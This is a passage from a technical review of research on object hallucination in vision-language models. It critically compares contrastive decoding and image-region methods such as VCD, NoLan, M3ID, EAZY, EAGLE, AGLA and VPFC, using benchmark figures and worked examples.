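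The co-occurrence score of two objects is the number of descriptions that mention both, divided by the sum of the numbers that mention each. If 300 descriptions mention a fork, 500 mention a plate and 200 mention both, the pair scores 200/(300 + 500), or 0.25. A caption's score is the sum of the scores of its pairs that contain a hallucinated object. Under the formula in the paper's main text, a caption with no hallucinated objects therefore always scores zero, so the higher scores of hallucinated captions are less informative than they look.

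The low probabilities don't clearly favour the language-prior view either. The model could be uncertain because the text and the image conflict, or because it reads the image poorly. Zhou and colleagues explain the late position by suggesting that earlier errors lead to later ones.

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added noise to images to see what VLMs rely on when an image is unclear. With a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and "yellow" and "green" became the more likely answers. On noisy COCO images, the models more often hallucinated objects that were common in the dataset. When a dining table was present, they also tended to hallucinate objects that usually appear with one. This shows that the prior overrides the image when the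 image is poor, but not whether it does so when the image is clear.

In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA caption clear COCO photographs and compared its next-token predictions with and without the image at each step. As the captions went on, the two predictions grew more alike and the number of hallucinated objects rose. Ren and colleagues found a similar trend in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, averaged 1.36 at the first token and 0.42 at the thirteenth.

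The same trend could have other causes. Favero and colleagues point out that later words are easier to predict from the text even when they are correct, as with "butter" after "peanut". Captions may also describe the largest and clearest objects first and the difficult ones later, which would increase late errors even if the language prior had no effect.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Brings the Frisbee*, edited images to test whether associations between scenes and objects cause hallucinations. They studied two VLMs, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, whose hallucinated objects often accompanied correct scene words such as "tree", "water" and "road". In one case, InstructBLIP described a boy running across a field as holding a frisbee that wasn't there. If the associations are a cause, adding an object that doesn't belong in the scene should weaken them and reduce hallucinations. Pasting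 an unrelated object into COCO images, such as a bird into a kitchen, lowered mPLUG-Owl2's CHAIRi (the share of named objects that are absent) from 17.5% to 12.1%. A related object lowered it only to 15.8%, and a related object blended smoothly into the scene raised it to 19.0%.

In a second edit, the researchers removed an object that often accompanies hallucinations. They expected error rates to fall, but on AMBER's version of CHAIR, InstructBLIP's rose from 9.0% to 11.7% and mPLUG-Owl2's from 9.0% to 12.9%. They suspect that the editing software left misleading traces when it filled the gap.

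Even a clear result would not show where the association comes from. The model could produce "frisbee" because of the word "field" in the caption or because of the green pixels. Only the first would be a language prior in the sense used here.

### Whether the encoder detects what the model gets wrong

Ren and colleagues tried to determine whether hallucinations come from the image encoder or the language model by testing the encoder on its own. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the version of POPE that uses COCO images and randomly chosen absent objects. For each question, they compared CLIP's vector for the image with its vector for the text "A photo of a [object]", and used the similarity to decide whether the object was present. This gave the right answer 83.0% of the time, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They concluded that the encoder can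 detect the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

The 83% is much weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the mistakes in the sample weren't hallucinated objects. On these questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8%. The questions covered 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects, so the model missed about 408 present objects and said that only 93 absent ones were present. The object was present in 81% of the mistakes, so a test that always answered "present" would score 81%.

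The encoder's precision and recall also imply that the encoder test gave the right answer for only about 15% of the absent objects for which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes". The test therefore usually made the same mistake as the full model in the cases that the language-prior view most needs to explain. A stricter similarity threshold might catch more of these errors, but it would also miss more objects that are present. Given the errors in POPE's "yes" labels, some of the 408 misses were probably correct answers.

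A better score for the encoder still wouldn't prove that the prior overrode the image. CLIP's text encoder learned to match CLIP's image vectors, whereas LLaVA's language model gets image information through the connector. The connector may lose the relevant information or pass it on in a form that the language model doesn't use. In either case, the language model would miss evidence that the encoder had captured, but not because the prior overrode it.

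In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with those of its language model given only the text. The KL divergence between the two averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones, so the wrong answers were closer to the text-only prediction. A strong language prior and weak evidence from the image would explain this equally well. With text alone, the model scored 47.6% and answered "yes" about half the time. If its text-only probabilities were close to even, any low-confidence answer would resemble them, and low-confidence answers are the most likely to be wrong.

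### Contrastive decoding

The repair that follows from the language-prior view is contrastive decoding, and Favero and colleagues derive a version of it from a simple model of how the image loses influence. Suppose a VLM's normal logits l are a mixture of the logits l\* of an ideal model, which uses the image fully, and the logits l′ that the VLM produces from the text alone:

l = g·l\* + (1 − g)·l′

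Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much weight the image still has. Solving for l\* gives

l\* = (1 + a)·l − a·l′, where a = (1 − g)/g.

If the image and the prior have equal weight, g is 0.5 and a is 1, which is the most common setting. Leng and colleagues use the same formula in Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), except that l′ is computed with a noisy image instead of no image.

In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each word's normal probability p by (p/p′)ᵃ, where p′ is its probability with the damaged input, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability from words that the image makes less likely to words that it makes more likely. If the two predictions are identical, nothing changes, however large a is. Contrastive decoding therefore can't correct the number of dwarfs if the picture has no effect on the logits. It can help only if the picture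 shifts the logits toward "six", but not enough for "six" to overtake "seven".

The broccoli caption gives a worked example. Suppose the model has written "A plate of food with broccoli and a", and its normal logits for "fork", "spoon" and "carrot" are again 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The table sets a to 1 and uses two imaginary photographs, one with a carrot and no cutlery, the other with a fork and no spoon or carrot:

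| Photograph | Word | Normal logit | Damaged logit | New logit | Normal probability | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrot | fork | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 57% | 31% |
| | spoon | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 19% |
| | carrot | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 8% | 51% |
| Fork | fork | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 57% | 36% |
| | spoon | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 35% | 59% |
| | carrot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 5% |

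With the first photograph, the subtraction works as intended. Damaging the input makes "fork" more likely and "carrot" much less likely, so the subtraction moves "carrot" from last place to first. With the second, "fork" is correct but also easy to guess from the text, so damaging the input doesn't change its logit. The image makes "spoon" slightly more likely, perhaps because the fork's handle looks like a spoon's, and after the subtraction this small error is enough to put "spoon" first.

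Subtraction can also promote absurd words. Suppose "violin" has a normal logit of −2 and a damaged logit of −8. Its new logit is 2 × (−2) + 8 = 4, which beats every other word in the table, although its normal probability was about 1%. The plausibility constraint prevents this by dropping every word whose normal probability is below a fraction β of the highest one. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1, so with "fork" at 57%, the cut-off is 5.7%, which removes "violin".

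The constraint can't stop the model from choosing "spoon", because its probability of 35% is well above the cut-off. The constraint can also remove the right word. If the normal logit of "carrot" in the first photograph were −0.5 instead of 0, its probability would fall below the cut-off and the model could no longer choose it.

### Four ways to damage the input

The subtraction penalises whatever the damaged input still makes likely, so the choice of damage determines which tendencies the subtraction removes. VCD damages the image in many small steps, each of which shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise. After enough steps, nothing of the image remains. With fewer steps, the outlines of large objects may survive, and VCD then also subtracts some real evidence.

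Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) changes the text but not the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) adds a misleading role to the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes ICD as acting through the Q-Former, which connects the image encoder to the language model in InstructBLIP. The misleading role can therefore change the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has no Q-Former, and its image tokens come before the question, so ICD can act only through the text in that model. ICD is a poor estimate of the language prior in both models because the run with the misleading role still has the image.

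*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), or SID, keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention, reselecting them for each new word. The paper argues that these tokens, which mostly come from regions unrelated to the question, encourage false associations between the image and the text. SID thus targets a mixture of the language prior and misleading parts of the image.

The fourth method, Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID) from Favero and colleagues, removes the image completely. This gives the most direct estimate of the language prior, although a model trained on images may behave oddly without one. M3ID also strengthens the correction as the caption grows, whereas *CRoPS* (2026) notes that SID keeps it constant. The strength of M3ID's correction at the t-th token is a = e^(λt) − 1. At the best-performing setting, λ = 0.02, this is 0.22 at the 10th token, about 1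 at the 35th and 6.4 at the 100th. To protect obvious words, M3ID skips the correction whenever the most probable word has a probability of at least 0.3.

Favero and colleagues tested M3ID on early versions of LLaVA, with COCO images and the prompt "Describe the image". The baseline was sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's CHAIRi fell from 8.1% to 5.9%, and the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 17.5% to 13.8%. The share of annotated objects that the captions mentioned rose slightly, from 53.3% to 55.1%, so the captions didn't improve by leaving objects out. Subtracting the same image-free prediction at a constant strength gave a CHAIRi of 6.3%, so most of the gain came from the subtraction itself rather than from increasing its strength over time.

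Too strong a correction made the captions leave out objects that were in the image, as the "spoon" example suggests. With λ at 0.1, CHAIRi was 7.2% and the captions mentioned only 45.5% of the annotated objects. Favero and colleagues describe a picture of a man with a dog on a leash. M3ID may leave out the man because the leash already makes a person predictable, which is the same reason it removes hallucinated words.

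### NoLan's adaptive strength

Ren and colleagues also subtract the image-free prediction, but they set the strength separately for each token. Their method, No-Language-Hallucination Decoding (NoLan), has a basic version that fixes a at 1. The adaptive version computes the KL divergence between the normal and the text-only predictions in both directions, takes the average D, and sets

a = 0.8 × (1 + tanh(1/D)).

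Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The value of a is largest when the image has barely changed the prediction, which Ren and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination because they define a hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image. But the word "butter" after "peanut" is also almost independent of the image, so NoLan applies its strongest correction to predictable words whether they are right or wrong. Its formula also has no plausibility constraint, so the whole vocabulary remains available.

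In practice the strength may hardly adapt. For LLaVA-1.5-7B's wrong answers on POPE, the two average divergences were 0.46 and 0.28, so D is 0.37 and a is 1.59. For the right answers they were 1.20 and 0.58, so D is 0.89 and a is 1.45. Individual questions will vary more than these averages, but adapting also made little difference to accuracy. On POPE's random questions about COCO images, the model's accuracy was 83.3% with ordinary sampling, 86.5% with the fixed version and 87.0% with the adaptive one. The half-point difference between the fixed and adaptive versions is 15 questions out of 3,000. On InstructBLIP-7B, the adaptive version did slightly worse than the fixed one (85.7% against 86.1%).

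The choice of damaged input seems to matter more. The next table compares VCD with NoLan on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. The accuracy and recall figures come from Leng and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, who use the same sampling baseline. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report:

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy | Recall | "Yes" to absent objects, of 1,500 |
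| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sampling | 79.0% | 72.8% | 223 |
| | VCD | 80.9% | 83.3% | 323 |
| | NoLan, fixed | 83.0% | 75.6% | 144 |
| | NoLan, adaptive | 83.6% | 76.3% | 137 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Sampling | 75.8% | 79.0% | 410 |
| | VCD | 79.6% | 79.4% | 304 |
| | NoLan, fixed | 82.0% | 75.7% | 176 |
| | NoLan, adaptive | 82.4% | 74.3% | 143 |

VCD increased hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which wrongly said that about 100 more objects were present. The model's accuracy rose only because it also recognised more of the objects that were there. But on InstructBLIP-7B, VCD reduced false "yes" answers by about a quarter. NoLan reduced them on both models, by 39% and 65% respectively in its adaptive version. These results best support the language-prior view, because NoLan subtracts the text-only prediction and removed the most hallucinations. However, InstructBLIP's recall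 also fell, so part of its improvement may come from answering "no" more often.

With InstructBLIP, ICD's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions is 80.9%, between VCD's and NoLan's. On the random questions it is 86.4%, higher than both versions of NoLan. NoLan's reported lead over M3ID for the 7-billion-parameter models, 86.7% to 70.3%, isn't a fair comparison because the M3ID figure comes from Favero and colleagues' older LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 84% of the questions before any correction. Visual Debias Decoding, which also weakens the language prior, is a fairer comparison. Under the same settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 85.49% and adaptive NoLan averaged 85.52%.

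NoLan also helped on open-ended questions. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, adaptive NoLan lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 76% to 68%, while the fixed version barely changed it (75%).

### Using attribution to choose what to damage

Noise affects the whole image equally, and a null image removes all of it. Some newer methods use a map of the image to damage only the parts that matter. This is meant to remove the evidence for the objects that are really there and keep the rest of the scene, so that anything the model still predicts is more likely to come from the language prior.

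*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) takes its map from DINO, an image model trained on unlabelled images, whose attention tends to settle on the main objects. The method averages the attention heads of DINO's last layer, enlarges the result to the size of the image, and replaces the highest-scoring 80% of the area with the image's average colour. The masked image is the damaged input in the VCD formula. Because the map comes from a separate model, errors in the VLM's own attention can't affect it. It also doesn't depend on the question, so the mask may miss the object that the question is about.

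LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 77.4% of POPE's adversarial questions correctly with regular decoding, 79.4% with VCD and 81.9% with the object mask. AGLA, an earlier method that keeps the image regions relevant to the question and hides the rest, reached 81.2%. The differences were smaller on Qwen-VL, which scored 81.1% with regular decoding, 81.6% with VCD, 82.9% with the object mask and 82.6% with AGLA. The COCO images used RePOPE's corrected labels, so the known errors in POPE don't explain the gains on those images.

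It's less clear that finding the object explains these results. Masking 20% of the image worked almost as well as masking 80%, with adversarial F1 scores of 85.8% and 86.2% on COCO images. The top 20% may already cover the main object, or the exact location may hardly matter. Testing masks of the same size in random places would distinguish these two explanations. Also, with the sign the paper gives for removing the most prominent region, its formula removes the least prominent one instead.

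*CHASD* (Contrastive Hallucination-Aware Step-wise Decoding; Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) chooses both where and when to damage the image. It builds on the observation that a VLM attends to different regions for different words and writes words like "of" with near certainty. If the model's normal prediction gives the most probable next token a probability of at least 0.5, CHASD leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it finds the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in the last layer (58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576), adds noise to those parts of the image, and applies the VCD formula with the usual settings.

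They compared CHASD with greedy decoding, VCD and SID. The POPE figures below are averages over adversarial questions from three image collections, and the last two columns give the shares of absent objects and of captions that contain one:

| Model | Decoding | POPE accuracy | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | 73.0% | 14.0% | 49.6% |
| | VCD | 72.0% | 15.7% | 50.6% |
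| | SID | 75.6% | 13.5% | 49.0% |
| | CHASD | 80.6% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Greedy | 74.5% | 21.6% | 52.2% |
| | VCD | 78.2% | 14.2% | 51.8% |
| | SID | 74.5% | 21.4% | 50.0% |
| | CHASD | 79.6% | 11.2% | 44.0% |

CHASD clearly reduced hallucination in InstructBLIP's captions. With CHASD, slightly fewer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an absent object, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent was no better than with greedy decoding. VCD made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse on all three measures, although it had seemed to help when compared with a sampling baseline. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, with COCO images only, CHASD raised adversarial accuracy from 80.8% to 85.0%, compared with 81.8% for VCD.

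The large POPE gains are hard to explain given how CHASD works. If nearly all of the probability is on "yes" and "no", the larger of the two is at least 0.5, so CHASD should almost never apply the contrast to these questions. It could do so only if the model also spread its probability over other opening words. The running times are inconclusive. CHASD took 1,069 seconds on one set of POPE questions, about the same as VCD (1,073) and almost twice as long as greedy decoding (564). This could mean that it often applied the contrast, but extracting the attention weights also takes time.

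Adding noise to the most attended patches won't change the logit of a word that comes purely from the text, so the formula can demote that word only if the noise lowers a rival word's logit. Because of its confidence threshold, CHASD also doesn't intervene when the prior makes the model confident in a false word, a limitation that Huang, Zhang and Luo acknowledge. If the model confidently answered "seven" for the image of six dwarfs, CHASD would leave the answer unchanged, even though this is the kind of error that the language-prior view describes best.

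## The view that particular image regions mislead the model

A false word can also come from the image. On this view, some region resembles an object that isn't there, or shows something that usually appears beside that object, and the model treats the region as evidence for it. The repair is to find and remove that region. Subtracting a text-only prediction can make such an error worse, as it did when "spoon" overtook "fork" in the earlier example.

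Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the main case for this view in *EAZY*. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe an image of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis. The caption mentioned many apples and a few oranges that weren't there, and left out the kiwis. The researchers found the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from the false words and replaced them with zero vectors. The new caption had no apples or oranges and mentioned "multiple kiwis".

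They then looked for the smallest set of tokens with the same effect and found three, all in the lower part of an area of papayas. The logit lens decoded these tokens as "apple" and "orange". Neither caption mentions papayas, so the repair removed the error without making the model name the fruit that caused it.

The request was the same in both runs, so the change must have started with the image tokens. The language prior may still have contributed. Apples are common at fruit stands, and this association could have led the model to identify an ambiguous patch of colour as an apple.

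### How EAZY chooses the tokens

An attention map is useful here only if a word attends to the object it names, and that depends on the layer. Che and colleagues took 500 COCO images with annotated boxes and measured how much of a word's attention to the image fell inside the right box. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and peaked at layer 15. Most other layers resembled the last one, where a few attention sinks took much of the attention. The measure doesn't correct for box size, so an object that fills half the picture would score 50% even if attention were spread evenly. The comparison between layers is still fair because the boxes are the same for every layer.

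A hallucinated object has no bounding box, so the researchers looked at examples. When the model wrote "television", it attended mainly to a microwave with a glass panel and a white frame. For "laptop" it attended mainly to a black notebook, and for "baseball glove" to a baseball. A microwave can look like a television, but a baseball doesn't look much like a glove, so the third example fits a learned association between objects better than a visual resemblance. For some other false words, the attention was spread over several regions.

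EAZY uses these maps to detect and remove hallucinations without anyone labelling them:

1. The model writes a caption with greedy decoding.
2. A language-processing program picks out the object words. For each one, EAZY finds the K image tokens with the most attention at layer 15 (K is 5 for LLaVA-1.5).
3. EAZY sets all of these tokens to zero, and the model writes a second caption.
4. EAZY treats every object that is missing from the second caption as a hallucination.
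5. EAZY restores the other tokens, keeps only the tokens of the missing objects at zero, and the model writes the final caption.

In the fruit stand example, the third step removes tokens for the bananas as well as the apples and oranges. The bananas are still in the second caption, so their tokens are restored. On average, the final pass leaves about 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens at zero.

The fourth step may wrongly remove a real object because the second caption diverges from the first, or because a few tokens are enough to cover the object. In one picture, EAZY removed a small, real ball on the ground. In another, the model's vocabulary split "microwave" into three tokens, each with its own set of image tokens, and the method erased a real microwave at the edge of the picture. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026)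 avoids divergence between captions by keeping the earlier text fixed. It paints the most attended regions grey and measures the new probability of the same word.

### Whether these tokens cause the false words

To test the idea more widely, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images that consistently made LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4o screened the captions, and people then labelled 333 real and 284 false objects. Zeroing the top five tokens of each false object removed 74.17% of the false objects and lowered the share of images with a hallucination from 100% to 31.73%. Zeroing the top eight tokens removed about 80% of the false objects, while doing the same for each real object removed only about 10% of the real ones.

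The starting figure of 100% comes from how the images were chosen. Greedy decoding reproduces the same errors when the input is unchanged, but almost any change to the input could remove a borderline word.

The contrast with real objects is better evidence, though it has another possible explanation. A real object often covers many more than eight tokens, so most of the evidence for it remains when eight are removed. Neo and colleagues replaced about 33 tokens to make the same model drop most real objects. The real objects that EAZY removed also tended to be small or at the edge of the image. A fairer comparison would match the false objects with real ones that occupy equally few tokens.

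The most important control would be to zero the same number of tokens at random positions. Che and colleagues do include a method called "random", but it changes what replaces the tokens and not which tokens they replace. All four methods in their comparison act on the five most attended tokens:

| Replacement | False objects removed | Images left without a hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 74.2% | 68.3% |
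| The average of all image tokens | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| A randomly chosen image token | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| A neighbouring image token | 61.3% | 55.2% |

These results therefore can't show whether attention picked the right positions. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Swapping in neighbouring tokens still removed 61% of the false objects, even though a token from the next patch of papaya should be about as misleading as the original. Much of the effect may come simply from disturbing the input.

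*Focus Matters* (2026) gives some support to this suspicion. It replaced the value vectors of the image tokens that received the least attention with an average. This lowered the log-probability of hallucinated words by 0.156, making them 14% less likely, and had a much smaller effect on real objects. The drop is too small to account for EAZY's results, but the difference suggests that hallucinated objects are more sensitive than real ones to changes in parts of the image that receive little attention.

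A different experiment supports EAZY. Zeroing a papaya token might remove information the encoder had brought in from elsewhere in the picture. But when the researchers instead erased the chosen patches from the original image, 39.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an absent object, compared with 38.8% when they zeroed the tokens. If position matters at all, the source of the error is probably in those patches.

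The amount of attention a model gives to the image can't separate false objects from real ones. *HaloProbe* (2026) compared words at the same position in a caption and found that models often attended to the image at least as much for false objects as for correct ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports similar amounts of attention for false and correct objects in the layers where image attention dominates. Both results are evidence against the idea that models invent objects because they attend too little to the image. They fit the view that particular regions mislead the model, but neither shows that the attended region produced the word.

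### EAZY on the standard benchmarks

The next table compares EAZY with greedy decoding and SID, the strongest competing method on most of these measures. Shikra is another open VLM that uses 256 image tokens.

| Model | Decoding | CHAIRs (captions) | CHAIRi (objects) | POPE accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | 49.6% | 14.4% | 81.4% |
| | SID | 44.2% | 12.2% | 84.8% |
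| | EAZY | 38.8% | 11.4% | 85.0% |
| Shikra-7B | Greedy | 55.8% | 15.4% | 80.9% |
| | SID | 44.8% | 12.8% | 80.0% |
| | EAZY | 26.6% | 8.9% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Greedy | 32.8% | 9.1% | 83.8% |
| | SID | 32.8% | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| | EAZY | 26.8% | 8.3% | 84.9% |

The gains on captions are large, especially for Shikra. Che and colleagues do not report caption length or the number of real objects mentioned with these scores, though both would help in interpreting them. EAZY and SID have the same CHAIRi on LLaVA-NeXT, although fewer of EAZY's captions contain an error. This could happen if EAZY's captions named fewer objects.

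On POPE, EAZY barely helps Shikra, and its lead over SID is at most one point on any of the three models. Ordinary beam search also scores 84.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no answer may contain no object word for EAZY to trace. EAZY hardly reduces general ability. Che, Liu and colleagues report in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, the conference version of the paper, that LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 1510.7 to 1496.2 on MME and from 64.3 to 64.1 on MMBench, two broad tests of VLMs.

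When used to detect hallucinated objects, EAZY correctly classified 78.8% of the objects in the 200 selected images. The internal confidence measure that Jiang and colleagues derived from the logit lens had an accuracy of 62.6%, and calling every object real would give 54%. EAZY's accuracy was lower on LLaVA-NeXT (71.9%) and Shikra (69.0%).

The reported precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B imply that EAZY caught about 73% of the false objects and mislabelled about 17% of the real ones. Those rates are good when nearly half of the objects are false, as in this test. In ordinary captions from the same model, only about 14 objects in 100 are false. If the two rates carried over, EAZY would flag about 10 false objects and 14 real ones out of every 100, and the final pass would zero the tokens of all 24. Many of the real objects might still appear in the final captions, but the number flagged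 is a reason to check how much those captions leave out.

### Searching for the region that causes an error

EAGLE's greedy search measures how hiding each region changes the answer, so it doesn't rely on attention. Chen, Guo and colleagues used it on RePOPE questions that a model had answered wrongly. The errors included "yes" answers about absent objects and "no" answers about present ones.

They attributed the correct answer instead of the one the model gave. If the model wrongly answered "yes", EAGLE ranked the regions by how much they supported "no". The regions that do least for the correct answer are then the natural suspects. The researchers removed the suspected regions step by step until the model's answer became correct, and recorded the share of regions they had removed. They also counted how many errors they could correct by removing at most 10% of the regions, which would be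 six regions out of 64. The table gives these results for EAGLE and the second measure for three other attribution methods:

| Model | Average share removed with EAGLE | Corrected within 10%: EAGLE | iGOS++ | LLaVA-CAM | TAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 19.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.5% | 80.4% | 37.6% | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 73.9% | 32.4% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
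| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.8% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 28.6% |

With the other methods, the average share removed was between 41% and 66%.

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly hidden by a fork. When the researchers removed the fork's head, the model identified the spoon, much as the kiwis appeared once the papaya tokens were removed.

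The weaker methods serve as an approximate random control, which EAZY lacks. Their insertion scores on these questions are roughly equal to their deletion scores, or lower, so by this test their rankings are no better than random. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, TAM scored 0.417 on both. Even so, removing up to 10% of the regions in the order these methods gave corrected between 19% and 42% of the errors. Many wrong answers are apparently so unstable that hiding a small part of the image changes them. On each model, EAGLE corrected 38 to 41 percentage points more of the errors than the best other method, so it does find regions that matter more than most.

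EAGLE has a large advantage, though, because its search is given the correct answer and favours regions that make that answer more likely. The same search might also find a small region whose removal turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Chen, Guo and colleagues ran their experiment only on errors, so the results don't show how often that would happen. If most correct "no" answers flipped just as easily, a correction rate of 77.5% would be poor evidence that the removed region had misled the model.

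EAGLE also has limited uses because it requires the correct answer. Someone has to know that the model is wrong before the search begins, and a yes-or-no answer known to be wrong can be corrected by reversing it. EAGLE is better suited to studying known errors, such as which objects a model tends to confuse.

### Hiding what the question doesn't concern

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Assembly of Global and Local Attention*, An, Tian and colleagues (2024) propose a repair that needs only the image and the prompt. They observed that a VLM's attention to an image looked much the same whichever object the question named. They suspect that regions irrelevant to the question then mislead the model. For example, a road may lead it to report cars that aren't there. Their method, AGLA, hides these irrelevant regions.

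AGLA uses a separate model, BLIP-ITM, to score how well the image matches the prompt. Like VaLSe, it computes each patch's relevance by weighting attention by a gradient, in this case the gradient of the matching score. It then masks the least relevant patches, hiding a share of the image equal to half the matching score. For example, a score of 0.8 hides 40% of the image.

The VLM then runs on both the original image and the masked one, and AGLA adds the two sets of logits:

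new logits = l + α·l_masked

where α sets the weight of the masked image. AGLA adds the second prediction where contrastive decoding would subtract it, because it treats the masked image as an improvement. It also applies the plausibility constraint.

AGLA and EAZY can do opposite things to the same region. Suppose the handle of a ladle makes a model report a fork. EAZY would zero the handle if "fork" attends to it. AGLA keeps the patches that best match the word "fork", which may well include the handle, and would mask the rest of the table. AGLA is more likely to help when the false word comes from an association, such as a plate that suggests a fork, provided that BLIP-ITM gives the plate a low score. Masking seems most necessary when the object in the question is absent, but the matching score should then be low, so AGLA hides only a small part of the image.

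Unlike EAZY, AGLA includes a test that masks random regions. On POPE's popular questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.9% with ordinary sampling, 83.6% when AGLA masked random regions, and 86.1% with the full method. The choice of region therefore matters, but masking random regions gave about 40% of the full method's gain.

A likely reason is that adding two similar predictions makes sampling less random, as An and colleagues point out. If the masked image gave exactly the same logits as the original and α were 1, every logit would double. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 for "fork", "spoon" and "carrot", the probability of "fork" would rise from 57% to 72% without any new information from the image.

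Greedy decoding removes this advantage. With it, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 83.6% to 85.0%. Judging by the precision and recall, false "yes" answers fell from about 135 to 120 out of 1,500, and the model recognised about 26 more of the objects that were there. The gain on the same questions was 5.3 points with one of the sampling methods, which draws from the 50 most probable tokens.

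AGLA also improved LLaVA-1.5's captions. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.0% with sampling to 43.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 75.2% to 78.9%. The drop in errors therefore didn't come from describing less of the image, although this comparison again uses sampling as the baseline.

### Wrong features and weak confidence

EAGLE's experiment counts a wrongly reported snowboard and a missed spoon as the same kind of failure. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that fabrication (naming an absent object) and omission (missing a present one) have different causes. In its account, a model fabricates an object when it confidently links the wrong visual features to it, and omits one when it has the right features but too little confidence in them.

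Their example of a fabrication is a picture of a toilet in which the model also reports a sink. The two often appear together in training images, so the model may have learned to treat some features of a toilet as evidence for a sink. This is a statistical bias, like the language prior, but it is in the link between image features and words, so a text-only prediction wouldn't contain it.

Their example of an omission is an image of a person holding a spoon. The model output that there was no spoon, although the attention heads that usually locate objects were focused on it. This is weak evidence that the model had the right features, since it may have attended to the spoon without encoding it as a spoon.

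When the researchers then strengthened attention to the regions that already received the most, the model answered "yes" more often. Strengthening attention to the regions that received the least made it answer "no" more often. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was in the image and whether or not the model's first answer was right. Attention to a region can therefore raise the model's confidence that an object is present without making its answer more accurate.

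That result also bears on EAZY. If the most attended regions support "yes" for both real and false objects, removing them should make any object less likely to appear in a caption. EAZY would then distinguish real objects from false ones because more support usually remains for a real object after a few tokens are removed.

Si and colleagues use the same result to explain why contrastive methods increase fabrication. They argue that SID, which subtracts the prediction based on the least attended image tokens, amounts to strengthening attention to the most attended ones. The two formulas are equal only if the normal logits are a weighted average of the logits from the two groups of tokens, which they don't show. But fabrication does increase in their results. On the adversarial COCO questions with greedy decoding, their scores imply that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" answers from about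 135 to 308, while cutting its missed objects from about 357 to 312.

Their own repair, Visual Potential Field Calibration (VPFC), uses their observation that the most attended image tokens tend to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. VPFC finds the centre of the most attended 25% of image tokens and slightly strengthens attention in a square of the same area around it (144 tokens, or 12 × 12, for LLaVA-1.5). If the tokens cluster, the square covers them and pushes the model toward "yes". If they scatter, the square includes many tokens that receive little attention, which push the model toward "no". To avoid a large change to the attention, VPFC measures how this small boost alters each attention head's output and adds four times that difference to the outputs of a quarter of the heads.

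VPFC raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 83.6% to 85.8%, while VCD and SID lowered it to 79.3% and 80.9%. VPFC's scores imply about 96 false "yes" answers and 330 missed objects, both fewer than without it. POPE's three versions use the same questions about present objects, so a method with greedy decoding should recognise the same number each time. But VPFC's scores imply that it recognised 82% of them in the random version, 83% in the popular one and 78% in the adversarial one. Either the settings differed between the versions or some of the figures are wrong.

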